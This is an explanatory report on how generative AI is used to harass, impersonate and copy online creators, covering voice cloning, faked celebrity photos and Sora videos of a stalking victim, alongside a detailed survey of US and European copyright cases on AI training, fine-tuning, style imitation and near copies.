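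Voice actors in both of Sharma's studies said people had used AI to put characters the actors had voiced into pornography. This can harm actors even if their face and name don't appear, because fans and clients know who plays the character. One interviewee in the PRAC3 study said it "reflects badly on me". Another had found a TikTok video that used a voice sample from her website. She thought it was harmless fan work until she realised AI had added words she never said, and she wondered who would be accountable if such clips became more extreme.

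These interviews are good evidence of what voice actors worry about, but they are less reliable as a record of AI misuse. One actor heard a political television commercial in what sounded like her own voice, though she had never recorded it. In their list of incidents, the researchers describe what seems to be the same commercial as a reused audition, which would not require a clone. They also list scam calls in a cloned child's voice, but mark them as hypothetical. The V.O.I.C.E study has less evidence about internet personalities. Its researchers mention influencers' reports of doxxing and impersonation, but the example they quote comes from a public official.

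One YouTuber in the V.O.I.C.E study had received anonymous messages hinting that someone would use their voice to ruin their reputation, though nobody had yet misused it. Such a threat is believable now that most people know voices can be cloned, and the sender can make it without creating a fake.

Mike Pollock, who voices Doctor Eggman in the *Sonic the Hedgehog* series, had been dealing with AI imitations of his characters for more than a year when he spoke to Gizmodo in 2023. He asked companies to remove his voice from their systems and commented on YouTube videos asking the uploaders to take them down. He took some comfort in being able to tell a client that a horrible recording was not him, but he can't do that if the client hears the recording and hires someone else without asking him about it.

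People also fake scenes for money, with no apparent grudge against the target. *Shameless Scammers Are Cashing in by Posting Fake, AI-Altered Paparazzi Shots* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes numerous accounts on X that posted altered photographs of celebrities that November. The pictures showed stars looking emaciated, kissing someone other than their partner, or heavily pregnant and carrying alcohol, with made-up stories in the captions. Some posters claimed to know about miscarriages. One picture was altered to put a cigarette in the mouth of a celebrity's 14-year-old child.

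The pictures were convincing largely because the accounts usually started from a genuine photograph and changed only a body, a face or an object in someone's hand. Comparing the pictures with the originals revealed some careless edits. In a supposed picture of a singer kissing a "mystery woman", the woman was wearing the clothes that the singer's fiancé had worn in the original. The same account showed the singer looking unhealthily thin on 2 November and several sizes larger a week later, then asked how her body had changed so fast.

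Harrison Dupré infers that the motive was profit. The accounts tended to be verified, which makes them eligible for payments from X when a post spreads widely, and many commented on each other's pictures, which may have helped the pictures spread. None of the posters she contacted had explained themselves. Whatever their motive, falsely claiming that someone drank while pregnant or cheated on a partner is defamatory in the ordinary sense of the word, because it damages the person's reputation. The targets were mostly celebrities, who attract many clicks. An account paid by the view has less reason to fake pictures of a little-known illustrator, but it might target a streamer with millions of followers.

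### Feeding an obsession

OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI-generated videos, in September 2025. Its "cameo" feature let users upload a short video of their face, then choose whether only they, their friends or any Sora user could put them in new scenes. They could also delete videos other people had made with their likeness (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Some users found ways around the app's limits within hours of its public launch.

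About a day after the launch, the journalist Taylor Lorenz said that a man stalking her was already using Sora to make videos of her. "It is scary to think what AI is doing to feed my stalker's delusions," she wrote. Tangermann's *Jake Paul Invites Users to Fake Him on Sora* presents her as one of several people whose faces appeared in videos without their opting in. Her public statement is the only evidence for the case, and it doesn't explain how the man got past the permission system.

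Lorenz worried about how the videos might affect the man who made them. A stalker who believes he has a relationship with a creator used to depend on material she had published, where he could misread a glance at the camera or a line in a livestream. With a video generator, he can produce the scenes he imagines, such as her saying his name, and watch them as often as he likes. She may not find out, because he never has to post them. Lorenz described a fear rather than an observed effect, and it is not known whether such videos make stalkers more dangerous.

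Investigators examining Florence's devices found that his Snapchat AI companion bore a "striking resemblance" to the professor in one of her social media pictures. The companion was separate from the chatbots he had made for strangers, and he seems to have kept it for himself.

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributes the decision to competition and a shortage of computing power, so it was not a response to stalking.

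### What AI adds to older harassment

Florence began harassing women in about 2008, long before generative AI. He pasted their faces onto other women's bodies, opened accounts in their names and published their addresses. One was still at school, and her classmates saw the pictures and teased her. Video threats depicting the target are also older than today's video generators. In 2023 a judge in Florida received a video in which a figure who looked and walked like her was hacked and shot to death. It was probably made with the character editor of a *Grand Theft Auto* game.

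AI has made this kind of abuse easier. For *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues asked 43 experts how generative AI was changing their work against online harm. They held five six-hour workshops in Asia, Europe and North America, one each on child safety, elections, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism.

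Experts in all five fields thought that attackers could now produce more harmful material, faster and with less skill. One harassment expert said that AI was much cheaper than "renting a troll farm", a group paid to post abuse, and that it made attacks easier to personalise. Another said that altering a picture had once taken Photoshop, expertise and time. The experts also saw the range of targets widening from celebrities to people such as teachers and school pupils.

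The study reports experts' informed judgement and did not count incidents. Only one of the workshops dealt with harassment. Google employs four of the five researchers and hosted the workshops, which took place between March 2024 and January 2025. The experts therefore spoke before Sora's launch and the flood of Grok images on X. The tools have since become easier to use, so the experts' view of cost and skill still holds. Their view of volume is harder to check, because we can't infer from the tools' low cost how many people choose to harass someone.

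How much realism matters depends on who has to believe the fake. A public official in the V.O.I.C.E study said that fake calls had sounded grainy and obviously false five years earlier but were now convincing, and that his wife had panicked several times. In swatting, someone makes a false emergency call to send armed officers to an address. The call has to convince the police, and cloned voices or simulated gunfire can make it more believable. One caller used fake gunfire to suggest a shooter was outside a high school in Washington state, and the school locked down for 20 minutes. By contrast, the address in Schalk's case was dangerous even if the imperfect clone convinced nobody.

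How easily harassers can personalise their abuse may matter more to creators than perfect realism. Making a video to frighten a particular streamer once took enough work to limit how many people would do it, but it now takes little. A creator with a modest audience may also have no manager or lawyer to help them respond. One of the child safety experts expected platforms to act faster for Taylor Swift than for an ordinary target.

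## When does copying a creator's work with AI infringe copyright?

Ines, the imaginary streamer, draws a fox and sells prints of it. People could use AI on her drawings in five ways. A company trains an image generator on a huge set of pictures that includes the fox. A fan fine-tunes a model on 40 of her drawings. Someone generates a new picture in her style, and someone else generates a near copy of the fox print. A viewer screenshots a half-finished sketch during her stream and has an image-to-image generator finish it.

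Copyright law treats these acts differently and usually allows people to imitate a style. The table describes the law as of December 2026 in the US, where the best-known lawsuits are.

| Act | Exclusive right touched | Who might be liable | How settled the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a general model on the fox | Reproduction | Developer | Unsettled. Two trial judges found fair use for books, for different reasons |
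| Fine-tuning a model on Ines's drawings | Reproduction, and perhaps distribution if the file is shared | Whoever fine-tunes it, perhaps the site hosting the file | Little tested |
| Generating a new picture in her style | Usually none | Usually nobody, under copyright | Mostly settled, but disputed at the edges |
| Generating a near copy | Reproduction, adaptation, and distribution if sold | User, perhaps the developer or seller | The copy can clearly infringe, but the developer's share of liability is unsettled |
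| Finishing her sketch | Reproduction and adaptation | User, perhaps the service | The tests are familiar, and the result depends on the pictures |

### What a copyright owner has to prove

To win an infringement case, Ines must show that she owns a valid copyright and that someone copied original expression from her drawing. Two artists who independently draw similar foxes do not infringe each other's rights. Courts usually infer copying from the defendant's access to the work and from similarities that coincidence would not explain.

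She must also show substantial similarity, meaning the defendant took enough protected expression to matter. Federal courts in California set aside unprotected elements, compare the rest one by one, and then ask whether an ordinary viewer would find the works similar overall. Courts in New York rely more on the ordinary viewer's impression. The fox's orange fur and white-tipped tail count for little because real foxes have them, but the tilt of its head, the curl of its tail and the arrangement of leaves around it count for much more, especially in combination.

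People can infringe copyright without knowing it. A user who has never heard of Ines and sells a near copy of her print is still liable, though ignorance may reduce the damages.

### Training a general model

Developers have to copy works to train on them. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup described how Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, made a working copy of each book it chose, then a cleaned copy, then a copy converted into numbers. A developer that trains on Ines's fox also has to copy it, and this touches her right of reproduction. The dispute is about whether fair use excuses the copying. The developer has to prove that it does, and judges weigh four factors:

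- **The purpose and character of the use.** Judges ask whether the use is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose and does not simply replace the original.
- **The nature of the work.** Creative work such as a drawing gets stronger protection than factual work.
- **The amount used.** Training takes the whole picture, but a judge may accept this if the purpose requires it.
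- **The effect on the market for the work, or on its value.**

In a suit by Andrea Bartz and two other authors, Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 that training Anthropic's models on their books was fair use. He called the use "spectacularly" transformative because the models had learned statistical relationships between pieces of text in order to write new text. He compared training to reading, and wrote that people may have to pay to get a book, but that charging them each time they remember it or draw on it in their own writing would be unthinkable.

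Two days later, his colleague Vince Chhabria decided a suit by thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey, against Meta over its Llama models. His *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) also found that the training was transformative and a fair use. But he thought that training on copyrighted works without permission would be illegal in most cases. He wrote that these authors had lost because they "made the wrong arguments" and had not gathered evidence for the right one.

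The judges disagreed most about market harm. Alsup compared competition from AI-written books to competition from schoolchildren who have learned to write well, which copyright does not prevent. Chhabria called this analogy "inapt" because one person with a model can produce countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time it would otherwise take.

The two judges also treated piracy differently, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) noted. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and meant to keep them indefinitely as a general library. Alsup treated this library as a separate use and refused to excuse it as fair use. Meta had also taken books from pirate sites, but Chhabria considered the downloads together with the training they were for.

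Anthropic settled the piracy claims in August 2025 for about $1.5 billion. The settlement covers only its past liability for pirated works, according to *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC*, a case summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. It does not license future training or change Alsup's ruling that training itself was fair use. A judge gave the settlement final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

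Both rulings concern text, and neither binds other courts. Both judges also found that users did not receive copies of the authors' books. Anthropic had put filters between its model and the public, and neither side's expert could get Llama to produce more than 50 words of any of the books. A company whose image generator gives users recognisable copies of Ines's fox would have a weaker defence.

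### The argument about a flood of similar work

The strongest argument for treating training as fair use is that copyright has always allowed people to learn from other people's work. Anyone may study Ines's fox drawings, work out how she handles fur and light, and sell their own drawings of foxes. If a model learns the same general lessons and its pictures copy none of her drawings, those pictures compete with hers without infringing. Meta and a group of law professors argued that this kind of competition should not count as market harm. If it did, illustrators could use copyright to hold back rivals who had taken only a style or a subject, which no illustrator owns.

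Chhabria rejected one argument Ines could make, that she has lost the fee a developer would have paid to train on her work. He considered it circular because every fair use deprives the owner of a possible fee for that use. If the lost fee counted, the owner would always win on this factor.

The argument against fair use starts from the purpose of copyright, which is to give people a reason to create. Chhabria argued that if a reader buys an AI-written romance novel instead of a human-written one, the first has replaced the second even if they share no sentences. Courts have seldom needed to consider this indirect competition because one similar book does little damage to another, but a generator can make millions of them. Training on the works it competes with can also make the generator a stronger competitor. Alsup himself found that Anthropic valued books like the plaintiffs' for their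 creative expression.

Chhabria called this harm "market dilution". He expected it to affect new and little-known authors more than famous ones, whose readers want books by them in particular. He also said AI might greatly affect some markets, such as the one for images. The U.S. Copyright Office had taken a similar view of the fourth factor in its 2025 report on AI training.

He dismissed the warning that rulings against the companies would stop the technology. A company that loses on fair use can often carry on if it pays for a licence, and Meta expected generative AI to bring in at least $460 billion over ten years. Meta had begun to negotiate with publishers and had discussed spending up to $100 million, but it found that authors usually held the rights individually and that no organisation licensed them collectively. This would be an even bigger obstacle with illustrators, most of whom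 have no publisher.

The thirteen authors had barely mentioned dilution. Meta's expert had found that the release of Llama 3 had no visible effect on sales of their books, and they offered almost nothing in reply. Ines would have to answer the same questions that Chhabria said they had left open: whether this particular generator can make pictures that compete with hers, whether those pictures compete with her prints, her commissions or neither, and how many sales she loses.

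His last question is the hardest. It should be answered by comparing the current market with one in which developers train only on work they are free to use. Generators would exist in that market too, and if they filled the print shops with pictures just as quickly, the unlicensed copying would have caused little of the harm. Chhabria thought that a language model trained without copyrighted books would be noticeably worse. Whether the same is true of image generators is a factual question, and companies such as Adobe already sell some that they say they trained on licensed and public-domain pictures.

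Removing Ines's drawings alone would make almost no difference to a model trained on two billion images. But the fourth factor also considers the effect if everyone did what the defendant did, so she could point to what the model would lose without any unlicensed illustrations in its training data. Chhabria's economic reasoning seems sound to that extent. However, his comments on dilution did not decide the case, and another judge is free to prefer Alsup's view.

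### The Third Circuit's ruling against ROSS

The first of these disputes to produce a federal appeals court ruling on fair use was about a legal search engine, not generative AI. ROSS Intelligence built the search engine, which competed with Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write short summaries of points of law, called headnotes. A contractor for ROSS wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court opinions, and took many of the questions from headnotes. The trial judge found that 2,243 headnotes had clearly been copied.

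On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled that ROSS's use of the headnotes was not fair use. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "an ordinary copyright case" because ROSS had used the headnotes for a very similar purpose and hoped to compete directly with Thomson Reuters. ROSS's advertisements compared the two products. ROSS argued that it had used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers, but the court found the use "minimally transformative at best", as reported in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work*.

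The ruling has clear limits. The court stressed that ROSS's tool was not generative, since it only found existing passages in court opinions. The decision binds federal trial courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, but most of the large suits over generative AI are in California and New York. PayAuthors, a website that tracks AI copyright cases, reported that the court gave ROSS until 3 November to ask for a rehearing (*Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing*, 2026) and that ROSS has said it intends to ask the Supreme Court to review the case (*ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review*, 2026).

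Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect the parties in other AI cases to test how far the Third Circuit's reasoning in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* extends. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners. By contrast, Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use.

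The ruling is useful to Ines because it means that copying work only for training is not an excuse in itself. The purpose of the trained product matters. A general chatbot has thousands of uses unrelated to foxes, so her case against its developer would look more like Kadrey's. A case against a company that trained a generator on illustrators' work in order to sell illustrations would look more like ROSS.

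### Does a trained model contain copies?

If a model contains a copy of the fox, everyone who shares the model may be distributing her work, and even if training the model was fair use, that may not cover them. Whether a model contains a copy varies from picture to picture. Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, generated 500 images for each of 350,000 pictures that appeared especially often in Stable Diffusion's training data, and recovered only about a hundred near copies. A general model is therefore unlikely to have memorised a little-known print, but it may have memorised a picture that thousands of websites have reposted.

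In the most important US case for illustrators, the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt in January 2023, and later added Runway, another AI company. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed them to argue that the image model is itself an infringing copy and that distributing it also distributes their works. According to NYU JIPEL, a law journal, he said the argument depended on whether the model contains their works in some form, and left that question for summary judgment, when a judge decides whether the evidence requires a trial.

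On 28 September 2026, Orrick moved the hearing on class certification and summary judgment to 29 September 2027, and there is no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). It was the second extension of about three months that year, and he wrote that he did not expect to grant any more.

Courts in Britain and Germany reached opposite answers within a week of each other in November 2025. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI in London but dropped its claim over training because it could not show that any training happened in the United Kingdom. It argued instead that Stability's model, Stable Diffusion, was an infringing copy brought into the country. The High Court rejected this because the model's weights did not store Getty's pictures. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on this point.

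In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT repeated in response to simple requests. The Regional Court held that the models did contain copies of the lyrics. It also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the copies in ChatGPT's answers. The ruling was open to appeal. The two courts differed partly because of the evidence, since lyrics that a model reproduces nearly word for word must be in the model in some form.

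German law is less favourable to creators at the earlier stage of data collection. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his photographs. LAION is a nonprofit that compiles lists of captioned pictures, which developers have used to train image generators. A Hamburg appeal court ruled against Kneschke in December 2025. European copyright law lets people copy text and images to analyse them automatically, although owners can opt out of commercial uses. The court found that the written objection on the website carrying his photograph did not count, because software could not reliably read it in 2021.

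### Fine-tuning on one illustrator's work

The fan who fine-tunes a model on 40 of Ines's drawings also copies them, and fair use is harder to argue for the fan than for a general developer. The developer can say its purpose is to teach a model what pictures look like, while the fan wants pictures that look like Ines's. If the fan sells those pictures, they compete with her prints and commissions, and she can point to specific customers and prices, evidence that the thirteen authors in the Meta case did not have.

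A model fine-tuned on 40 drawings may also memorise some of them. To show that the LoRA file contains a copy, Ines would need to get a recognisable version of one of her drawings out of it. If she could, uploading the file for others to download might also infringe her right of distribution. If the file contained only her style, that argument would fail, leaving only her claim over the copies made in training.

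Someone who fine-tunes a model on a creator's work at home, without sharing or selling anything, has a better defence because this has almost no effect on the market for that work.

The website that hosts the file did not make the copies. US law generally protects sites that store users' uploads if they meet certain conditions, including removing infringing material after a valid notice. A site without this protection could be liable for contributing to its users' infringement, but the Supreme Court narrowed that kind of liability for internet providers in March 2026. AI companies and copyright owners are now arguing about what the decision means for them. None of the Bartz, Kadrey and ROSS cases involved a model adapted to imitate one creator, so they don't directly settle whether fine-tuning infringes copyright.

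### A new picture in the same style

If someone generates a fox that Ines never drew, but with her soft outlines, autumn colours and sleepy eyes, copyright will usually not help her, because courts generally treat style as an unprotected idea. Alsup said that someone who memorised the best modern books and wrote in a blend of their styles would clearly not break copyright law.

However, the judge was talking about lessons from thousands of books. He noted that Claude had not given users any one author's identifiable style, and he assumed only for the sake of argument that copyright could protect such a style. His ruling therefore does not settle cases where a user asks for a particular illustrator's style by name.

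Style can still matter in an infringement case. In 1984 Columbia Pictures advertised the film *Moscow on the Hudson* with a poster that resembled Saul Steinberg's New Yorker cover showing a Manhattan resident's view of the world. A federal judge in New York ruled for Steinberg in 1987. The judge treated style as one part of expression, but the poster also copied specific buildings, details and the arrangement of the scene. Steinberg would probably have lost if the studio had taken only his spidery line and childlike perspective.

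Defendants in AI cases rely on this distinction. EVOX Productions, which owns a large library of car photographs, sued several companies, including Stability AI, over about 104,000 of those images. In October 2026, three of the companies argued that the generated pictures copied only a photographic "look", according to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026). No court had ruled on that argument at the time.

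Ines would have a better claim if the fox were a character. Copyright can protect a character with distinctive traits that stay the same across works. If her fox always has a torn left ear, a green scarf and a lantern, a picture of that fox in a new pose may infringe even though it matches none of her drawings. An illustrator who complains about stolen style should check whether the generator has also copied her characters.

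Creators may also be able to sue under laws against misleading customers. In the Andersen case, the artists also sued Midjourney under the Lanham Act, the federal law on trademarks and false advertising, for false endorsement and for copying their "trade dress", a distinctive look by which customers recognise who made a product. Orrick let both claims proceed in 2024 because customers might plausibly think the artists had endorsed Midjourney, according to IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024). Because these claims depend on confusion, someone who openly sells "AI foxes, not by Ines" may avoid them, and a beginner whose style nobody recognises will struggle to show that anyone was confused.

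Illustrators also benefit from the rule on style, since Ines herself learned from other people's pictures of foxes. But a generator can imitate her far faster than another artist could. That speed may justify a new rule for machines, though courts cannot easily derive one from a law that treats style the same way for everyone.

### A near copy

In the simplest case, a generated picture closely matches the fox print. It reproduces her work, or adapts it if the user has changed something, and selling it also infringes her distribution right. Fair use would rarely excuse selling a copy as a decorative print, because the copy serves the same purpose as the original and takes her customers.

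Ines still has to prove that particular AI images are similar to particular pictures of hers, not just that the AI used her work. A freelance artist accused the publisher Hachette of using AI to turn his artwork into covers for Sandra Brown's novels. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that a federal judge dismissed his claims for now in July 2026 because he had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the covers. Fenwick's *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward* describes the first Andersen ruling, in 2023, in which Orrick was sceptical that every output must infringe because the training data included protected works.

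To prove that the seller copied, Ines would normally show that the seller had seen her print. Someone who typed "fox in autumn leaves" into an AI model may never have seen it, but the model's developer may have trained on it. If the training set is public, she can search it for her picture. Otherwise, she may need a court to order the developer to disclose what it used. If the user uploaded her print as a starting point, the uploaded file would prove copying, but she would need to obtain it.

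The most obvious person to sue is the user who orders and sells the copy, but that user is often anonymous and has little money. The developer may be directly liable if the court decides that its system made the copy, or indirectly liable if it encouraged infringement. Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal are testing these theories in a lawsuit against Midjourney. Midjourney is trying to narrow the case by citing the Supreme Court's March ruling, and the studios reply that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. A win for the studios would help Ines, but their case involves characters that almost any judge would recognise.

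### Finishing a sketch

The viewer who captures Ines's unfinished sketch and has AI colour and complete it gives the generator her actual drawing. Uploading it makes a copy, and the finished picture is probably an adaptation if her lines, pose and composition survive. Ines can easily prove access if she has a dated recording of the stream. Whether the finished picture infringes depends mainly on how much of her sketch it still contains. If the generator kept only the idea of a fox sitting on the left, the two may not be substantially similar.

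The viewer's use of the drawing is not transformative in the legal sense just because the AI added new material. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. His version looked different, but the court found that, as licensed to the magazine, it served substantially the same purpose as her photograph, which was to illustrate a magazine story about Prince. A completed fox that someone posts as an illustration serves much the same purpose as the drawing Ines was about to finish.

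The second fair-use factor also favours her. Courts give more protection to unpublished work, partly because the author should decide when and in what form it first appears. Under US law, displaying a work in public does not by itself publish it, so a sketch shown only on a livestream may still count as unpublished.

The viewer is the most likely defendant. An online service that ran the generator might share liability. If the viewer used an open model on a home computer, there is no service to sue.

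### Voices and songs

Copyright covers a recording of a creator's voice and the words or music in it, but not the voice itself. US law expressly bars the owner of a sound recording from using that copyright to stop someone from making a new recording that imitates it, however closely. Congress wrote this rule with human imitators in mind, but it also applies to new sounds from a voice clone. In July 2025, a federal judge in New York relied on it to dismiss part of a suit by two voice actors against Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices. The actors could not use copyright against new speech that merely sounded like them.

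Creators whose voices are cloned can claim infringement if someone copies their recordings to train the clone, as long as they own those recordings. Voice actors often do not, because the contract may give the recording to the client. Streamers and independent musicians are more likely to own theirs. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's list of AI cases, the independent country musician Anthony Justice has brought a class action against the music generator Suno over training on copyrighted recordings, and the large record labels had already sued Suno.

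If a cloned voice sings an existing song, the clip also copies the music and lyrics. The songwriter has a copyright claim, but the singer has none unless they wrote the song or the clip includes part of their recording. A singer without a copyright claim has to rely on laws that protect a person's voice.

### Fan art and fan fiction

Suppose Ines also draws characters from a video game, and someone generates a near copy of one of these drawings. The game company owns the characters, so her drawing may itself be an adaptation that needed permission. US copyright does not protect any part of a work in which the author has used someone else's material unlawfully. In 1989 a federal court in California applied this rule to a writer who had proposed a story for a new *Rocky* film and then accused Sylvester Stallone of copying it. The court held that the story had no copyright protection because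 the writer had used Stallone's characters without permission.

The person who copied Ines could make the same argument against her. She would have to show that her drawing was lawful, either because the company allows fan art or because the drawing was fair use, such as a parody. Even then, she would own only what she had added, such as the pose, the background or a new costume. Many companies tolerate fan art without formally permitting it, and a lawsuit would force Ines to say in public whether she had permission. A fan-fiction writer faces the same problem if a company trains an AI model on her stories.

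### Creators who have not registered

Copyright in the United States begins as soon as someone draws, writes or records an original work, but the owner of an American work generally must register it before suing. According to Crowell's *California Federal Court Trims Lawsuit Against Stability AI, Midjourney, and DeviantArt*, Judge Orrick's first Andersen ruling dismissed the copyright claims of Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz because they had not registered their works, but let Andersen's claim over training go ahead. Foreign works are exempt from this rule, so an illustrator who lives and publishes only in Spain could normally sue without registering.

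The date of registration affects how much a copyright owner can recover, even for foreign works. An owner who registered before the infringement began, or within three months of publication, can ask for legal fees and for damages set by law, which reach $150,000 a work if the infringement was wilful. An owner who registered later has to prove actual losses or the infringer's profits. If Ines registered late and someone sold 30 copies of her print at $15 each, the sales would total $450, and few lawyers would take the case.

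Class actions can also leave out creators who haven't registered their work. The Anthropic settlement pays about $3,000 a book, but only for books whose owners had registered them by certain deadlines. Novelists with publishers were likely to qualify because publishers often handle registration, whereas an illustrator who posts a drawing every day would have to register her work herself. The Copyright Claims Board, a small-claims tribunal in the U.S. Copyright Office, can hear cases worth up to $30,000. An owner can file a claim there once she has applied to register, but the person she accuses can opt out.

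Some YouTube creators have tried to avoid the registration requirement by suing under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that forbids people to bypass measures that control access to copyrighted works. In January 2026 the owners of three channels, including the comedy channel h3h3, sued Snap, after bringing similar suits against Nvidia, Meta and ByteDance. They allege that the companies bypassed YouTube's technical barriers to download videos for AI training. The law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act, and courts have generally not required registration for these claims.

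The weakness of this approach is that anyone can watch most YouTube videos for free. The companies can argue that YouTube's barriers prevent copying but not access, and the law does not forbid bypassing a barrier that only prevents copying. If the creators win on this point, someone with thousands of unregistered videos could have a larger claim than a novelist with one registered book.

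## How are copied works and ownership claims turned against their makers?

Some people who copy a creator's work with AI mean no harm; they like her style and want more of it. Others keep copying after she objects, put hateful words into her drawings, or claim they made her work first. Harassers can also misuse copyright procedures to take a creator's income or find out where she lives.

### A model named after an illustrator

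In autumn 2022, friends and fans wrote to Hollie Mengert, an illustrator and character designer in Los Angeles, about an AI model that imitated her work. A Reddit user had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 of her illustrations and put the model online for anyone to use. People typed her name to request pictures in her style. Baio interviewed both Mengert and the model's maker for *Invasive Diffusion* (2022).

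Mengert found it "invasive" that her name was on a tool she knew nothing about. She would have refused permission, and she could not have given it for some of the pictures because they belonged to clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House. She also didn't think the model had captured her style. She said it could mimic her brush textures and some of her colours and shapes, but not the expressions and relatable characters that people hire her for. She could distance herself from something weird that strangers made with a generic image tool, but her name was attached to this model's results.

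Ogbogu Kalu, an engineering student in Canada, trained the model. He wanted to produce a series of comic books and knew it would take him years by hand. He had not known Mengert's work until he helped another Reddit user who was trying to imitate it. The training took about two and a half hours and cost less than $2. Kalu thought that it was legal, that nobody can copyright a style, and that the technology was inevitable. On Reddit he argued that anyone who used Stable Diffusion at all was doing the same thing, so the line between that and fine-tuning on one living artist was arbitrary. He was less sure when Baio asked whether the artist should have a say, and said this case was different because it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them".

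Kalu had put Mengert's name on the model partly out of fairness, because he didn't want to seem to be hiding whose work he had used. When Baio told him how Mengert felt, Kalu replied "That's fair enough", and two minutes later he gave the model a generic name and added a note that she was not affiliated with it. Two days after that, he released another model, trained on 40 images by the comic book artist James Daly III.

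He had addressed Mengert's objection to the use of her name but not her objection to the training. Leaving her name off the model hid its source, but including it made her seem involved. He could have avoided both problems only by asking her first, and she would have said no. He was also more confident about the law than was justified, since courts have hardly considered fine-tuning on one artist's work.

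### Imitation after a refusal

The fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski had made his objections public before someone released a model of his style. By 2022, more people were using his name in image prompts than Picasso's or Leonardo da Vinci's, according to Harrison Dupré's *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*. Rutkowski worried that AI pictures would flood the internet and make his work impossible to find. That autumn, he and other artists asked Stability AI to remove their work from its models. In November, the company made it harder to imitate particular artists but did not remove his pictures from the training data.

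In 2023 a user of Civitai, a model-sharing site, released a LoRA file for imitating Rutkowski's style. He said a replacement seemed like a good idea because the artist's name had been one of the most used in prompts and "now it's mostly gone". He offered to delete the file if Rutkowski contacted him, but believed "an accurate immortal depiction of his style" was in everyone's interest.

Under this offer, Rutkowski would have to find each file and write to its maker, even though he had already said no to the company and to the press. Meanwhile, anyone could make another file for a couple of dollars. The change to Stable Diffusion had also given his admirers a reason to make these files.

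The illustrator Sam Yang, who posts as SamDoesArts, got at least one AI model that imitates his style disabled. The model's Hugging Face page, *Sam Yang on Stable Diffusion*, carries a notice that it was disabled because the artist gave an explicit "no consent". The notice links to a YouTube video and mentions no court ruling or finding of infringement. A site can therefore act on an artist's refusal without first settling whether a model infringes copyright.

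The person who filed *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint about another imitation of Yang, wrote that Yang had "adamantly disallowed" the use of his art for AI. Someone replied that styles are not copyrighted, then asked whether Yang had a licence for his own pictures based on the television series *Squid Game*.

The people in the dispute over models of Yang's work argued about copyright and consent, and none of the models' makers gave a reason for imitating him. Some people have described the models as retaliation for his objections, but neither page supports that. Someone may ignore an artist's refusal out of spite, or because they like the pictures and don't think the artist's wishes matter.

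In *Copyright infringement*, a report to Hugging Face, the artist Bwant accused a user of stealing the artist's work and training a model on it "as a harassment campaign against me". A Hugging Face staff member invited the uploader to comment and asked Bwant for a takedown notice if the two could not agree. The uploader wrote that "quite a bit more" had gone on elsewhere and offered to remove the model if it really infringed copyright. The exchange does not establish who was right, but the complaint about harassment became a question about copyright. Whether a model infringes hardly depends on whether its maker wanted to torment the artist or was a devoted fan.

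### Comics with new words

Cartoonist Sarah Andersen, who is suing Stability AI and other companies, had dealt with hostile copying for years before image generators were widely available. In *The Alt-Right Manipulated My Comic. Then A.I. Claimed It*, Andersen (2022) writes that users of a 4chan politics board noticed her semi-autobiographical comic strip in late 2016, edited it to advocate genocide and deny the Holocaust, and spread the results online. She thinks they chose her because she is a woman, her comics lean feminist, and her simple drawings are easy to alter.

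Most of the edits were crude, but a few were convincing. One used her own drawings and changed only the words. Someone also appeared to have made a typeface from her handwriting, which she found particularly violating. Some readers believed the comics were hers and sent her outraged messages. She had to clarify her position to her publisher, and she changed her phone number after receiving late-night calls. Twitter and Reddit rarely took the pictures down. Long after the campaign ended, she was still writing differently, trying to guess how someone might twist each drawing.

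People did all of this by hand. Andersen believes her career survived because each picture took time and effort to make, and she could work faster than they could.

In October 2022, a fan sent Andersen a picture they had generated using her name as a prompt. It was imperfect and apparently not malicious, but it disturbed her because a generator could produce several such pictures in seconds. She feared that harassers would no longer be held back by the time it took to make them. When she tried some generators, they reproduced her main character's black hair, fringe and striped shirt, but none imitated her well enough to threaten her career.

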